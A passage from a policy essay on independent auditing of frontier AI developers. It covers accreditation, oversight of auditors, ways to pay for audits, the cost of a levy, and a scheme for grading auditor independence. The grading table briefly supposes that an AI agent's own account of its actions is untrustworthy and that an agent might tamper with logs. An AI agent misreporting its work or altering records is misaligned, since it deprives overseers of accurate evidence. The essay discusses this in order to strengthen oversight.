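Brundage and colleagues propose that the field set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so that a group could qualify to test for biological risks without being an expert in computer security. They would also require a cooling-off period for staff who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

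An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that Congress created after Enron. It would be a nonprofit that could strike off bad auditors, and the government would have the final say over its standards. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law.

Audit firms can compromise their supervisor too. KPMG hired some of the accounting board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board's inspectors planned to examine, then revised its paperwork for some of them. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI board would be more vulnerable, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers. It could protect itself by choosing audits to inspect at random and at short notice, so that no advance list could leak.

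Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore alternatives to developers paying their auditors, but none of the eight next steps they recommend is a particular way of paying. That seems right given how little evidence there is. A trial in Gujarat paid auditors from a central pool, but it made three other changes at the same time, and nobody has run a similar trial on AI evaluators. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could all get work from a larger audit market, so they have an interest in arguing for more audits.

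Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a different arrangement in which the government licenses private verification bodies. The government would set the goals, and each body would devise its own tests. Developers could volunteer for verification and gain some protection in lawsuits if they passed. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI audit firm, as wanting accreditation before anything else, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

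Licensed bodies could update their tests faster than a legislature could. But if developers choose between them, each body will be tempted to offer an easier test. The legal protection that comes with a pass also makes passing more valuable, even if the test is poor, as capital rules did for AAA ratings. A common minimum test, which the government could repeat, would limit the damage.

### Five ways to pay

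| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, through an industry fund | The fund | The fund fears losing its largest contributors |
| Developers, through a regulator's pool | The regulator | The regulator may not want to learn that it missed something |
| Insurers | The insurer | It cares only about losses it covers, and competes for customers |
| Business customers | The customers, or a developer they trust to choose | They want to keep using the product, and ignore harm to others |
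| Taxpayers | A government body | The government may want the developer's investment or use its models |

The most detailed plan for an industry fund comes from Tech Policy Press. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and rotate the evaluators, who could report interference through a protected channel. A pool run by a regulator would work similarly, but developers couldn't leave it. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law, so the legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the state choose the auditors.

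UL is a good precedent for insurers, but insurers cap what they pay. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for tests that would prevent the rest. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that the risks are hard to insure and also calls for stronger liability laws. Insurers may be more useful for ordinary failures. Desai describes a new scheme that combines accountants' reports on a company's controls with certification of its AI agents and quarterly retests.

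Business customers could afford to fund deep audits. Fathom estimates their 2025 spending on AI at $37 billion, and a thousandth of that, $37 million, would buy up to 37 of them. But like magazine subscribers, these customers pay for tests that help them directly. A carmaker will pay to learn whether an AI assistant distracts drivers, but will leave taxpayers to fund tests of whether the same model can help build a weapon.

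### What a levy would cost

If each of the accord's six signatories got one deep audit a year for $1 million and a permanent team of six evaluators for $3 million a year, the total would be $24 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and Meta about $201 billion. A levy of 0.004% on the revenue of those two companies would cover the full amount, with Alphabet paying about $16 million and Meta $8 million. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $20,000 at the same rate.

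Revenue is a poor basis for the levy, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and a specialist AI company could pay very little however dangerous its models were. Tech Policy Press would instead charge 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates would be $10 million to $50 million for each leading developer. A single developer paying $50 million could cover the full cost of the example twice.

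So a levy could easily raise enough. Keeping the fund independent of the companies that pay into it is harder. If Alphabet supplied two thirds of the money and could withdraw, the fund would depend on Alphabet as an evaluator depends on a dominant client. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, which is a strong argument for putting the levy in law.

### Grading independence

A label of "independent" hides most of these differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, would replace it with three grades from 0 to 3 for audits of AI agents. Two of the scales run as follows:

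| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | Nothing, since it is the AI agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited party pays | Changes made after an outsider has witnessed the record |
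| 3 | An organization that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before anyone has witnessed the record |

The third scale measures how much technology the auditor shares with what it is auditing. This matters when auditors use AI, since a model may overlook its own kind of mistake. If the auditor and the audited system each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

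chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the evaluator and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, ten are worth fewer than two independent ones.

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An Illinois audit could therefore never score above 2, because the developer hires and pays the auditor. It would score at most 1 if the auditor relied on logs the company could have altered. METR's work at Anthropic would also score below 3 for control, because METR has no enforceable right of access.

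Ghanem and Al-Bander would still report the separate grades, which avoids the problem that led the Dutch test reviewers to drop single overall grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that even three grades of 3 wouldn't show that the auditor had asked the right question.

### Audits that arrive before the auditors

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. In December 2026, thirteen months remained. Putting a team of six at each of six developers would take 36 people, or 72 if a second team repeated each team's work. The accord's signatories have given themselves until the end of the month.

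If good auditors are fully booked, developers will hire whoever is left. Suppose a careful audit costs $600,000, a superficial one costs $100,000, and both satisfy the law. A developer saves $500,000 by choosing the superficial audit, and readers of a heavily redacted report may not be able to tell which kind they are reading about, so the law guarantees customers to weak auditors. Phasing in the audit requirement, starting with developers of the most capable models, would give the field time to train people.

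Legal definitions also go out of date quickly. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to build in 2026 will take an eighth of that in 2029, so a developer could then build it without triggering the Illinois law. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" rather than specific methods. That wording can stay current as the technology changes, but frontier AI has hardly any generally accepted standards yet, so in the first years auditors will have to decide for themselves what it means.
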